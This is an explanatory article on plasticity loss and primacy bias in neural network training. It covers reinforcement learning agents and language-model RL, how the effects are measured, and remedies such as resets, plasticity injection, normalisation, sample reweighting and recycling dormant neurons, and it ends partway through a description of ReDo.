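# Primacy bias and plasticity loss after strongly rewarded early training tasks

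## How a trained network can become slow to learn

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to learn from new data within a fixed amount of training. Plasticity loss is a decline in this ability caused by earlier training. A network that has already spent a long time on one task sometimes learns the next task more slowly, or less well, than a fresh network of the same design. Primacy bias, a narrower idea from reinforcement learning, is a network's tendency to overfit to its earliest experience in a way that harms later learning. Both matter when developers train one network on many things in a row, as they now do to build game-playing agents and language models.

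### A small agent and its moving targets

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards instead of copying correct answers. For example, an agent might learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run. At each step, it receives a description of its situation (joint angles, speed), picks an action (how hard to push each joint) and receives a reward that increases with the robot's speed. The mapping from situations to actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, and a discount factor γ, just below one, makes later rewards count slightly less.

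A push that costs speed now may prevent a fall later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. Many agents therefore train a value function, a network that estimates the total future reward from a situation. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the agent builds a training target out of its own next estimate. This is the temporal-difference target:

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next situation)

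Suppose the estimate for the current situation is 4, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next situation is 5 and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the update moves the current estimate part of the way from 4 to 5.5. Thousands of updates later, the estimate for the next situation has risen to 8. When the robot returns to the same spot and earns the same reward, the target is now 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that this drift continues even if the policy and the inputs stay fixed, because the target depends on weights that training keeps changing.

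The inputs also change as the agent learns. A robot that cannot yet stand collects data about lying on the floor, but once it has learned to run, it collects data about running. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) distinguish target non-stationarity, where the right output for a given input changes, from input non-stationarity, where the inputs themselves change. They consider non-stationarity the most likely cause of plasticity loss, though the studies they review differ on which kind does more damage.

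Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it at random, so that they need to collect less new experience. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per step of new experience. It was 0.25 in DQN, an early agent for Atari games, and is 1 by default in soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for simulated robots. Raising it lets the agent learn more from each step, but also means more training on old data. At any replay ratio, a buffer that keeps every step favours early ones, because they are available for longer. If an agent draws one stored step at random after each new one, over a million steps it draws step 1,000 about seven times on average, and step 900,000 about 0.1 times. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name both the buffer and high replay ratios as standard components that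 make primacy bias worse.

### Language models and checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. In pretraining, the network first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to these later stages, places preference tuning on pairs of ranked answers next, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the outcome. Real pipelines have more steps. The open Olmo 3 models, whose energy use *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) studies, went through pretraining, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to long texts and SFT on worked reasoning before the family split into separate variants.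 By the time such a model receives its first reward, it has been through several stages of training, any of which could count as its early experience.

In RLVR the policy is the language model itself, which maps a prompt to probabilities over texts, and the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm is GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others, by a formula that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets out:

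advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes correct answers more probable and wrong ones less probable. GRPO also clips the incentive to change any answer's probability too far in one update, and it usually subtracts a penalty for drift from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model. GRPO has no value function, so explanations of plasticity loss based on drifting value estimates do not directly apply to it. The training data still shift, however, because the model trains on its own answers.

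If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. According to *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, this happens when tasks are too easy or too hard, and also when the model's answers have become too alike. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is higher when the output probabilities are more spread out. If four candidate next words each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 1.39. If the probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.17, and the model will almost always choose the most likely word.

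Low variety also affects what a model can solve in several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on a single attempt, Pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with a 5% success rate on a single attempt therefore has a Pass@64 of 96%. At large k, Pass@k tracks coverage, the range of problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

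### What counts as plasticity loss

Klein and colleagues offer a definition general enough to cover most earlier ones. Train the used network on a new task, and train a freshly initialised network on the same task with the same optimiser and budget. Then subtract:

plasticity loss = final error of the used network − final error of the fresh network

A positive number means the earlier training did harm. For language models, comparing against a model trained from random weights is rarely useful, so the fresh-start baseline is usually a copy of the same base model trained only on the later task.

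An invented example shows what the baseline is for. A network gets 1,000 updates on each task it meets.

| Training | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A | 90% |
| B only | B | 80% |
| A, then B | B | 65% |
| A, then B | A | 50% |

The plasticity loss is the 15-point gap between the two scores on B. The 40-point fall on A, from 90% to 50%, is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while training on a new one. Either can occur without the other. If the network had scored 82% on B and 50% on A, it would have forgotten much of A without losing any plasticity. In practice, retaining A also conflicts with learning B, because holding weights still protects A but obstructs B. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses the usual name for this tension, the stability-plasticity dilemma.

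Scoring 65% on B after 90% on A does not show that training on A damaged the network, because B may be harder. If a fresh network also reached only 65% on B, training on A would have done no damage. A 15-point gap between the trained and fresh networks after 1,000 updates might close after 10,000, so a single score cannot distinguish a network that learns slowly from one that has stopped improving.

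In reinforcement learning, an agent may also learn slowly because its own behaviour determines its data. A robot that never gets off the floor collects no data about running, so it can't learn to run even if its network is fully plastic. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, warn that reinforcement learning experiments confound the ability to learn with the ability to generate informative data, and they expect less definitive results there than in supervised learning. One check is to inspect the data the agent collected, as Nikishin and colleagues did for an agent that was making no progress at swinging a pole upright, a task that gives reward only near success. About 2% of the trajectories in its replay buffer had reached the goal. The agent had found rewarded behaviour but its network still failed to learn from it, so poor exploration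 is an unlikely explanation. The corresponding check in GRPO is to count the prompts whose sampled answers all earn the same reward. If most prompts are like this, learning will stall even in a fully plastic network.

Primacy bias is harder to identify because the term includes a claim about the cause. Overfitting to early data is only one possible cause of worse performance on task B. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes a rival account by Hussing and colleagues, in which the first data cover too few of the possible actions and the value estimates diverge early. The term has also taken on a broader meaning in work on language models. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the early experience is pretraining, and the bias is a tendency to improve on problems the model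 already handles well while harder ones lag. This bias concerns which problems improve, so testing whether the network has also become worse at learning requires a separate baseline.

### Measuring plasticity

One method is to train a network on a long series of tasks and record how well it learns each. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) built such a series from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two randomly chosen classes apart, with 1,200 training images, 250 passes through them and a test on 200 new images. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. Because the classes were paired at random, late tasks were on average no harder than early ones, so the decline had to come from the network.

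When task difficulty changes, comparing the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch can correct for it. Dohare and colleagues (2024) taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time. Accuracy would drop as classes were added even with perfect plasticity, so they trained a new network from scratch at each stage for comparison. The incrementally trained network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and finished 5% below the one trained from scratch. An experiment with only a few tasks could therefore have suggested that earlier training helps.

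The other method uses a probe, a held-out task that is not part of the main training. The experimenter pauses the main training, trains a copy of the network on the probe for a fixed number of steps, records the result and discards the copy. Because the probe is the same each time, the tasks in the main run don't need to be similar. Lyle and colleagues deliberately use an arbitrary probe. They give the network 2,000 steps to fit targets made by applying a very high-frequency sine function to the output of a randomly initialised network. Earlier training should give little head start on these targets. However, they are less realistic because useful tasks have structure, and Lyle and colleagues accept that other targets might give different results.

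A probe can also give misleading results if the network's predictions shift during training. Value estimates tend to grow as an agent improves, so fixed targets would lie increasingly far from the network's output. Lyle and colleagues correct for this by centring the targets on the network's average prediction. Bordne and Biedenkapp instead set each target to the network's own prediction plus a random offset between −1 and 1, which keeps the starting error roughly constant throughout training. Their score is the share of that error removed in a fixed number of steps, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8.

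Probes can also use natural data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models on eight languages in repeated cycles and tested them by training copies on Vietnamese. They used each model's own result after the first cycle as the baseline, rather than an untrained network. Their curves therefore combine any loss of plasticity with whatever training on the other languages contributed to learning Vietnamese.

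### Where the idea came from

The first demonstrations came from psychology, where researchers wanted to know why people recognise and produce early-learned words faster than late-learned ones. In *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity* (2000), Ellis and Lambon Ralph trained small networks on one set of patterns, then added a second set while still training on the first. The networks never learned to tell the late patterns apart as well as the early ones. Ellis and Lambon Ralph traced this to a gradual reduction in plasticity.

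Smith, Cottrell and Anderson, in *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, presented all 200 patterns from the start instead of in stages. The patterns a network learned earliest still ended with the lowest error, with a correlation of 0.75 between the time of learning and the final error. This is weaker evidence for an effect of order, because the patterns learned first may have been easier. They tended to be the ones most similar to the rest of the set. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of acquisition effects in word reading and other tasks*, found little early advantage in networks that learned to read words with normal spelling-sound regularities. The advantage appeared when early and late words shared neither spelling nor sound, so that nothing learned from the first group helped with the second.

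Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modelled their experiment on infant cataracts, which can leave lasting poor vision even after surgery because they occur during a critical period of development. They trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones for 160 further passes through the data, the same amount of sharp training as a control network received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error rose to as much as three times the control's. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay before the switch to sharp pictures does not explain it.

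The damage depended heavily on the kind of early data. Upside-down pictures and shuffled labels did no lasting harm. Pure noise did less harm than blur, which Achille and colleagues suggest is because the network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blur that they have no fine detail. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later reported critical periods even in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. In these networks, critical periods depend mainly on the depth of the network and the structure of the data.

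The word "primacy" comes from studies of human judgement. People who receive a sequence of facts often generalise from the first few and pay less attention to the rest. Solomon Asch showed that the same facts in a different order produce different impressions of a person. Nikishin and colleagues cited his work in 2022 and borrowed the name for a similar tendency in reinforcement learning agents. They began with an extreme case, an agent that trained 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience.

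## Heavy training on the first experience, and resetting the network

Nikishin and colleagues tested this extreme case, which they call heavy priming, with soft actor-critic (SAC) on quadruped-run, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run. The agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 steps. With batches of 256 samples, it trained on each of those steps about 256,000 times. It then went back to its usual one update per step, but almost a million new steps later it had still not recovered.

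Nobody trains an agent this way on purpose, but much milder overtraining also did harm. On the same task, an agent making nine updates per step performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and fresh weights. The new agent's returns rose quickly towards the highest the task allows.

This buffer swap rules out the explanation that the failing agent had collected useless data. It comes close to the fresh-start comparison that defines plasticity loss, since both networks face the same task and share much of the same experience. However, the agents differ in more than their weights, because the failing agent made its first updates on very little data, while the new agent began with a large and varied buffer. Starting over with all the data therefore works, but the swap doesn't show which feature of the old weights caused the failure. Heavy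 priming doesn't isolate the cause either, because it combines a huge number of updates with very narrow data, and afterwards the agent's bad policy keeps producing bad data.

### Overfitting or runaway value estimates

Nikishin and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, finger-spin. They collected 1,000 random steps and primed SAC for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. The value estimates began at a sensible level and then grew far too large, even for situations and actions in the buffer. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no discounted total reward can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The network was failing to fit the data it had trained on, whereas an overfitted network is normally accurate on its training data and wrong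 elsewhere.

Hussing and colleagues trace the growth to actions the agent has never tried. The training target includes the estimated value of the next action, which the current policy chooses. With only 1,000 steps in the buffer, the policy often picks an action that isn't in the data, so no observed reward corrects an estimate that is too high. The policy then shifts towards the overvalued action, and the inflated estimate enters the next target, which raises the estimate further. The Adam optimiser probably speeds this up because it carries over momentum from past gradients. To test this explanation, they forced the policy to stay close to actions in the buffer during priming. The estimates still diverged, but much less.

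Their remedy changes one line of the network. A value network can be split into early layers, which turn the situation and action into a list of numbers (the features), and a final layer, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Hussing and colleagues divide the features by their overall length before the final layer:

normalised features = features / length of the feature vector

The features now always have length one, so any large value must come from the final layer's weights. With this change, the value estimates no longer diverged, and the agent began to learn immediately after 100,000 priming updates. It had made as many updates on as little data as the agents that struggled. On finger-spin, at least, heavy training on early data does little lasting harm if the value estimates don't diverge.

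Even without the remedy, many primed agents eventually learned. More priming mostly delayed learning, because the agent first had to unlearn its inflated values. In some runs, the value estimates instead fell sharply, the features collapsed into fewer independent directions, and the agent sometimes did not recover. Hussing and colleagues used a different task and ten times as many early steps, so their result does not directly contradict the failure on quadruped-run. But it suggests that a run of a million steps may be too short to show that the damage is permanent.

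Hussing and colleagues saw the same divergence in ordinary training on humanoid-run with 32 updates per step. It occurred at arbitrary points in training as well as near the start. They conjecture that it depends on how much of the range of situations and actions the data cover, rather than on how early the data arrive. If they are right, "primacy" is a misleading name for this part of the problem. Nikishin and colleagues had defined the bias broadly enough to allow several causes, and they too reported a run in which inflated values failed to come down after hundreds of thousands of steps. According to Klein and colleagues, research has since shifted from early overfitting to causes that can be measured inside the network.

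### How often an agent sees its early data

The overfitting account still has simple arithmetic behind it, since a buffer that keeps every step favours early ones. Suppose an agent draws from such a buffer uniformly at random. At step j the buffer holds j samples, and the agent draws R × B of them, where R is the replay ratio and B the batch size. It therefore draws any particular sample R × B / j times on average at that step. Adding this up from step i, when the sample arrives, to the end of training at step N gives:

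expected draws = R × B × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ R × B × ln(N/i)

With a batch size of 256, one update per step and a run of a million steps, the agent draws the sample from step 1,000 about 1,770 times, the one from step 100,000 about 590 times and the one from step 900,000 about 27 times. Over the whole run, the first tenth of the agent's experience supplies 33% of all draws and the last tenth about 0.5%. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this formula with upper and lower bounds in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*.

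Raising the replay ratio multiplies all these counts equally, so it does not increase the relative weight of early data. At 32 updates per step, the counts become about 56,600 for step 1,000 and 860 for step 900,000, still a ratio of 66 to 1. However, a higher replay ratio makes the agent train more heavily while the buffer is still small. An agent that starts updating immediately at 32 updates per step will have made 64,000 updates by step 2,000, which is not far from the conditions Hussing and colleagues created deliberately.

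Drawing early data frequently makes overfitting to it possible but doesn't prove that it happens. At step one million, data from the first 1,000 steps makes up only 0.1% of an average batch. Most of the extra exposure came much earlier, and later updates may have overwritten its effects.

### Resetting the network

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed replacing the weights of the network's last few layers, or of all its layers, with new random values at regular intervals. They also clear the optimiser's stored averages for those weights. They keep the replay buffer and resume training immediately, with no separate period to prepare the new weights.

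They tried this on three agents. SPR learns to play Atari games from the screen, SAC controls simulated robots from readings such as joint angles, and DrQ controls similar robots from camera images. The Atari benchmark, Atari 100k, allows only 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, while robot task scores range from 0 to 1,000.

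| Agent | Layers reset | Interval (steps) | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | all | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

For SPR and DrQ, the 95% confidence intervals with and without resets do not overlap. For SAC they do (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them), so its gain is less certain. These are also each method's best results across several settings, and the best setting differs. Separating SAC's scores by replay ratio gives a more informative picture:

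| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, SAC scored lower with resets than without, although the confidence intervals overlap. Without resets, SAC got steadily worse as the number of updates per step increased. With resets, it could benefit from extra updates up to a point, and it still learned reasonably well at 256 per step, where SAC without resets had almost stopped learning. Most of the main reported gain therefore comes from resets allowing the agent to benefit from heavier training. That training takes more computation. A reset adds almost none, but the best agent with resets made nine updates per step, compared with one for the best agent without them.

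The benefit of resets also depends on the noise in the training targets. An agent can build its target from the next n rewards plus its own estimate of the rewards after that. A larger n relies less on the estimate but adds more random variation. Nikishin and colleagues expected noisier targets to cause more overfitting and so make resets more useful. For SPR, resets made no difference at n = 3 but improved the score by up to 40% at n = 20.

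How much of the network to reset depends on where it stores what it has learned. Resetting all of SPR's layers clearly hurt its performance, probably because the early layers had learned to interpret the screen and would take long to retrain. SAC's inputs are joint readings that need little interpretation, so it can relearn everything after a full reset. In DrQ, resetting only the value network gave most of the benefit. The first reset usually helped most, but some tasks needed several. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten over a run.

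Nikishin and colleagues also tried resetting DrQ's layers to the exact random values they had at the start. The agent did as well as with new random values, so its problem was not simply unlucky initial weights. Training hardly changed when they cleared only the optimiser's averages. The optimiser could still contribute to runaway values, because Adam's averages fade within about 1,000 updates, but weights it has already pushed to extreme values stay there.

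### What a reset costs

Resetting the network makes an agent perform much worse for a short time. On cheetah-run, where resets brought no major benefit, performance fell after each one and recovered within a few thousand steps. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, saw the same sharp drops every 200,000 steps. At SAC's default settings, resets still raised the final return from 95 to 120 on their humanoid task and from 650 to 780 on their quadruped task. Their method, which adds a little noise to the weights every ten updates, reached 150 and 850 without the drops. These drops may be acceptable in a simulator, but they are a serious problem for an agent that has to perform well while it learns.

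Recovery after a reset depends on the replay buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, the reset network can quickly relearn a policy from the experience stored there. Klein and colleagues therefore consider full resets mainly suitable for agents with a buffer. Without one, resets risk catastrophic forgetting, though they may be feasible if they are rare enough. A language model trained with GRPO on freshly sampled answers has no comparable store to relearn from, and resetting all its weights would also erase its pretraining. Partial resets, which keep a scaled-down copy of the old weights, are a gentler alternative.

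A buffer is also of little help if it contains nothing useful. Hussing and colleagues tried SAC on the dog tasks, in which a simulated dog with many joints has to stand, walk or run. With resets, SAC did no better than a random policy, because value divergence stopped the agent from learning anything and it failed the same way after each reset. With normalised features and just one update per step, SAC did very well on all of the tasks. Hussing and colleagues conclude that resets work only if the agent can earn some reward before the next reset.

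### Adding fresh weights without changing behaviour

The improvement after a reset might come from new experience rather than restored plasticity. A reset suddenly changes what the agent does, so the agent may encounter situations it would otherwise have missed. Hussing and colleagues suspect this happened on one of their tasks, where resets seemed to counteract overly pessimistic value estimates.

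Removing exploration from the experiment is one way to avoid this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on an Atari game and saved its policy every 10 million frames. For each saved policy they built a fixed dataset of situations and their true values, then trained one network on the datasets in order. The network took longer and longer to fit each new dataset, while a network that started each dataset with fresh weights did not slow down. Both networks had the same data, so exploration can't explain the gap, which directly measures plasticity loss.

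For a live agent they devised plasticity injection, which adds fresh weights without altering the network's outputs. It leaves the early layers in place and freezes the later layers, known as the head. It then creates a new head with random weights, makes two identical copies of it and trains only one:

output = old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − copy of new head (frozen)

Suppose the old head estimates a value of 7 and the new head, with its random weights, outputs 0.3. The total is 7 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 7, as before. If training later moves the new head's output to 1.3, the total becomes 7 + 1.3 − 0.3 = 8. The injection initially changes neither the agent's behavior nor the number of weights in training. If the agent then learns faster than an untouched copy, a lack of plasticity had probably been slowing its learning.

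Nikishin, Oh and colleagues tried this on Double DQN, a value-based agent, across 57 Atari games. The agent had stopped improving in both Phoenix and Assault, but the injection doubled its final score in Phoenix and made no difference in Assault. This showed that the two plateaus had different causes, which could not be seen from the learning curves alone. When they looked more closely at Assault, they found that the agent was failing to explore. At around 2,800 points, the game enters a new phase that requires a previously irrelevant action.

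The timing of the injection also indicates when plasticity loss starts. In Phoenix, injecting fresh weights after 25 million frames already helped, so the network had probably lost plasticity by then. In Space Invaders, injections after 25, 50 and 100 million frames gave similar results, and the benefit appeared only late in training. Across all the games, the injection helped more when the replay ratio or the learning rate was higher, and less when the network was larger. Some games showed signs of plasticity loss even though Double DQN makes few updates per step by default. Klein and colleagues take this as evidence that a high replay ratio amplifies plasticity loss but is unlikely to be its main cause.

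In this setting, plasticity injection raised the overall score by 20% compared with other methods applied to a running agent. Resets, shrink-and-perturb (a form of partial reset) and widening the network made no significant difference. Resets also did not help SAC at one update per step.

A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one, because the injection preserves the network's outputs, even wildly wrong ones, and so may fail to help an agent whose values have diverged. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they describe restored plasticity as their best interpretation of the gains rather than a proven cause. The injection also increases the network's total number of weights, though not the number being trained, and each result comes from only three runs.

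### Normalisation instead of resets

If resets work by preventing overfitting, other standard ways to prevent overfitting should help too. Nikishin and colleagues tested L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They tried 11 strengths of L2 on the heavily primed agent, and it did not recover with any of them. In ordinary training, both methods lowered SAC's score, from 501 to 412 with L2 and to 219 with dropout. On finger-spin, however, Hussing and colleagues found that both methods reduced the harm from priming, and that dropout recovered a good part of the final performance.

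Neither test covered layer normalisation, which has since become one of the most successful remedies. It subtracts the mean from the inputs to a layer's units, divides them by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps the network's signals in a stable range however large the weights become. Klein and colleagues surveyed about 50 methods and found that general techniques like this tend to do better than those designed specifically to preserve plasticity. They advise starting with layer normalisation or spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, and adding partial resets only if those are not enough.

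Hussing and colleagues directly compared feature normalisation with resets on 15 robot tasks. SAC with normalised features and 8 updates per step roughly matched SAC with resets and 32 updates per step, without the repeated drops in performance that resets caused. At 32 updates per step, combining normalised features with resets gave the best average score, so resets fixed a problem that normalisation did not. Part of that problem was in the policy network, since resetting it alone recovered much of the difference.

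Klein and colleagues draw a similar lesson from *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), which tested many combinations of remedies on SAC. Resets with layer normalisation and resets with L2 were among the best. In the same experiments, however, layer normalisation greatly improved performance on the dog tasks, where gradients tend to explode, but reduced it on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. General advice may therefore not hold for a particular task, and nobody can yet predict from a task's properties which remedy will suit it.

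### Giving old data less weight

A reset replaces the weights but leaves the buffer unchanged, and Kang and colleagues argue that resets alone are therefore not enough. They trained SAC with ten updates per step, layer normalisation and seven resets over a million steps. They measured the value network's error on data of different ages every 100,000 steps. Resets greatly reduced the error, but the error on the newest data still rose during training. Kang and colleagues conclude that the agent was still overfitting to its early experience.

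Kang and colleagues count draws over the whole run, but a fully reset network has trained only on the draws made since its last reset. Suppose the last reset came at step 800,000 of 1,000,000, with a batch size of 256 and one update per step. By the exposure formula, the final network has trained on each sample that was in the buffer at the reset about 256 × ln(1,000,000/800,000) = 57 times, whether the sample came from step 1,000 or step 700,000. A sample from step 900,000 gets only about 27 draws. A full reset therefore removes the advantage of the earliest data but leaves a smaller disadvantage for data collected after the reset. Higher error on the newest data may partly arise because the network has had less time to learn from them.

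Kang and colleagues address this by drawing old samples less often. Each sample's weight shrinks by a fixed fraction per step until it reaches a minimum. In one experiment the fraction was 0.0001 and the minimum 0.1, so a sample's weight fell to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and reached the minimum after about 23,000. Without a minimum, old data would effectively vanish, which in practice can hurt performance. They also added new layers to the value network during training. Together, the two changes improved the final score over resets alone by 53% on humanoid-walk and 27% on HalfCheetah, another running task. The results don't separate the effect of the sampling from that of the new layers.

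In a separate comparison on four tasks, Kang and colleagues replaced their decaying weights with a scheme designed to even out how often the agent draws each sample over the whole run. This should have helped a great deal if unequal exposure were the main problem, but it brought only marginal gains, and on some tasks none, while favouring recent data brought clear gains. The evidence is modest, with three runs per task, but it suggests that the benefit comes more from concentrating on recent data than from treating all data equally.

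Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, offer a reason why new data need the help. After k rounds of data collection, the latest round makes up only 1/k of the buffer. If the network has already fitted the older data as well as it can, those data exert no net pull on the weights, and the pull of the new data is scaled by 1/k. By round 1,000, new experience has a thousandth of the influence it would have on its own. The derivation assumes a perfect fit in every round and ignores the extra pull from moving targets. Neither condition holds exactly in real training, so the decline is likely to be less regular.

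To counteract the decline, they introduced sample weight decay, which reduces a sample's weight in a straight line as it ages:

weight = the larger of (minimum weight) and (1 − age/T)

If T is 500,000 steps, a sample that is 100,000 steps old has a weight of 0.8, and one that is 400,000 steps old has a weight of 0.2. The agent draws each sample with probability proportional to its weight. Wu and colleagues tested the method with three algorithms on Atari games and simulated robots, and reported gains of 13.7% to 30.1% in the interquartile mean. On a hard humanoid running task, the largest gain came at five updates per step, the highest replay ratio they tried there. The network for this task already included layer normalisation, so the weighting gave a benefit that normalisation had not. The weighting also beat plasticity injection and shrink-and-perturb on the same task, and combining it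 with shrink-and-perturb worked best.

As a check, Wu and colleagues reversed the weights so that the agent drew old samples more often. It learned less than with uniform sampling, and its gradients were smaller, as their theory predicts. But recent data may be more useful simply because they come from a policy close to the current one, and so cover the situations the agent now meets. Wu and colleagues' bound on the agent's performance supports this explanation, since it depends on value errors along the paths of the current and best policies, not on errors in old data. Even a fully plastic network might therefore do better with recent samples. Wu and colleagues measure plasticity by the sparsity of the network's gradients, which is less direct than comparing how well the network and a fresh one learn a new task.

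## Neurons that fall silent, and recycling them

A reset discards working weights along with faulty ones. If only some of a network's neurons have stopped learning, replacing just those should do less harm. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to find and restart such neurons.

The usual building block of the networks in these studies is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged, and if not, it outputs zero. A unit is dead if this total is negative for every input the network receives, so that it always outputs zero. Small changes to a dead unit's weights make no difference to its output, so its gradient is also zero, and training those weights cannot revive it unless its inputs change. Dormancy is a looser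 condition that also covers units with very low activity.

### The dormancy score

Sokar and colleagues score each neuron by comparing its activity with that of its layer:

score = neuron's mean absolute activation / average of this value across the layer

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. In a layer of four neurons with mean activations of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the layer average is 1, so each neuron's score equals its mean activation. The last neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.025 or 0.1, but not at zero, because it still fires a little. If all four activations shrank to a tenth, the scores would stay the same. The score therefore measures a neuron's activity relative to its neighbours and can't detect a layer that goes quiet as a whole.

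By this formula the scores in a layer average 1, so in the example they add up to 4. The paper's text says they sum to 1, which would mean dividing by the layer's total instead. The thresholds only make sense with the formula as printed. DQN has a layer of 512 neurons, where scores summing to 1 would average 0.002, so at a threshold of 0.025 a neuron would need about 13 times the average activation to avoid being classed as dormant.

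### What makes neurons go dormant

When Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily, even under the strictest possible threshold, which counts a neuron as dormant only if its score is exactly zero. Dormancy also rose in SAC and in a version of DrQ that plays Atari.

To find the cause, they first used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, training a network on 10,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a sharp jump at each shuffle.

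In the next experiment, an agent learned from a fixed dataset of recorded play, so its inputs no longer depended on its behaviour. Dormancy still rose when the agent computed its targets from its own changing estimates, but fell when it trained on the same data with fixed random targets. Dormancy can therefore increase without changing inputs, and changing targets seem to be the main cause in these experiments. Changing inputs could still contribute elsewhere.

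In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, then replaced the labels. For a short time after the change, the gradients pushed some units' totals down on all inputs at once, and the number of dead units rose. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, replacing all the labels at once did a lot of harm, while replacing the same total number 1% at a time did little.

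More updates per step of experience (a higher replay ratio) also produced more dormant neurons in DQN, and its scores fell. Extra updates at the same learning rate make training more aggressive, so Sokar and colleagues tried cutting the learning rate to a quarter at a replay ratio of 1. This reduced dormancy and improved the scores, but many neurons still went dormant.

Sokar and colleagues found that neurons in DQN's second-to-last layer mostly stayed dormant once they became dormant. As training went on, the set of dormant neurons overlapped more and more with those that had been dormant earlier. Deleting dormant neurons during training did not lower the agent's score, so they were contributing nothing to what the agent could already do. This doesn't show whether their dormancy made new things harder to learn.

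Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network that had trained on the game DemonAttack at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant neurons. They then trained it and a fresh network to reproduce the outputs of another, successful DQN agent. The fresh network improved throughout, while the used one got worse. This gap directly measures plasticity loss, but it does not isolate dormancy as the cause, because the used network's other weights had also changed. The used network's share of dormant neurons also kept rising even though the targets were now fixed, so moving targets can't fully explain dormancy.

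### How ReDo works

ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", adds a periodic repair to ordinary training. In the Atari experiments it worked as follows:

1. Every 1,000 training steps, run a batch of 64 samples through the network and compute every neuron's score.
2. Select the neurons at or below the threshold, which was 0.1 in most experiments.
3. Give each selected neuron new random incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
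4. Set its outgoing weights to zero.

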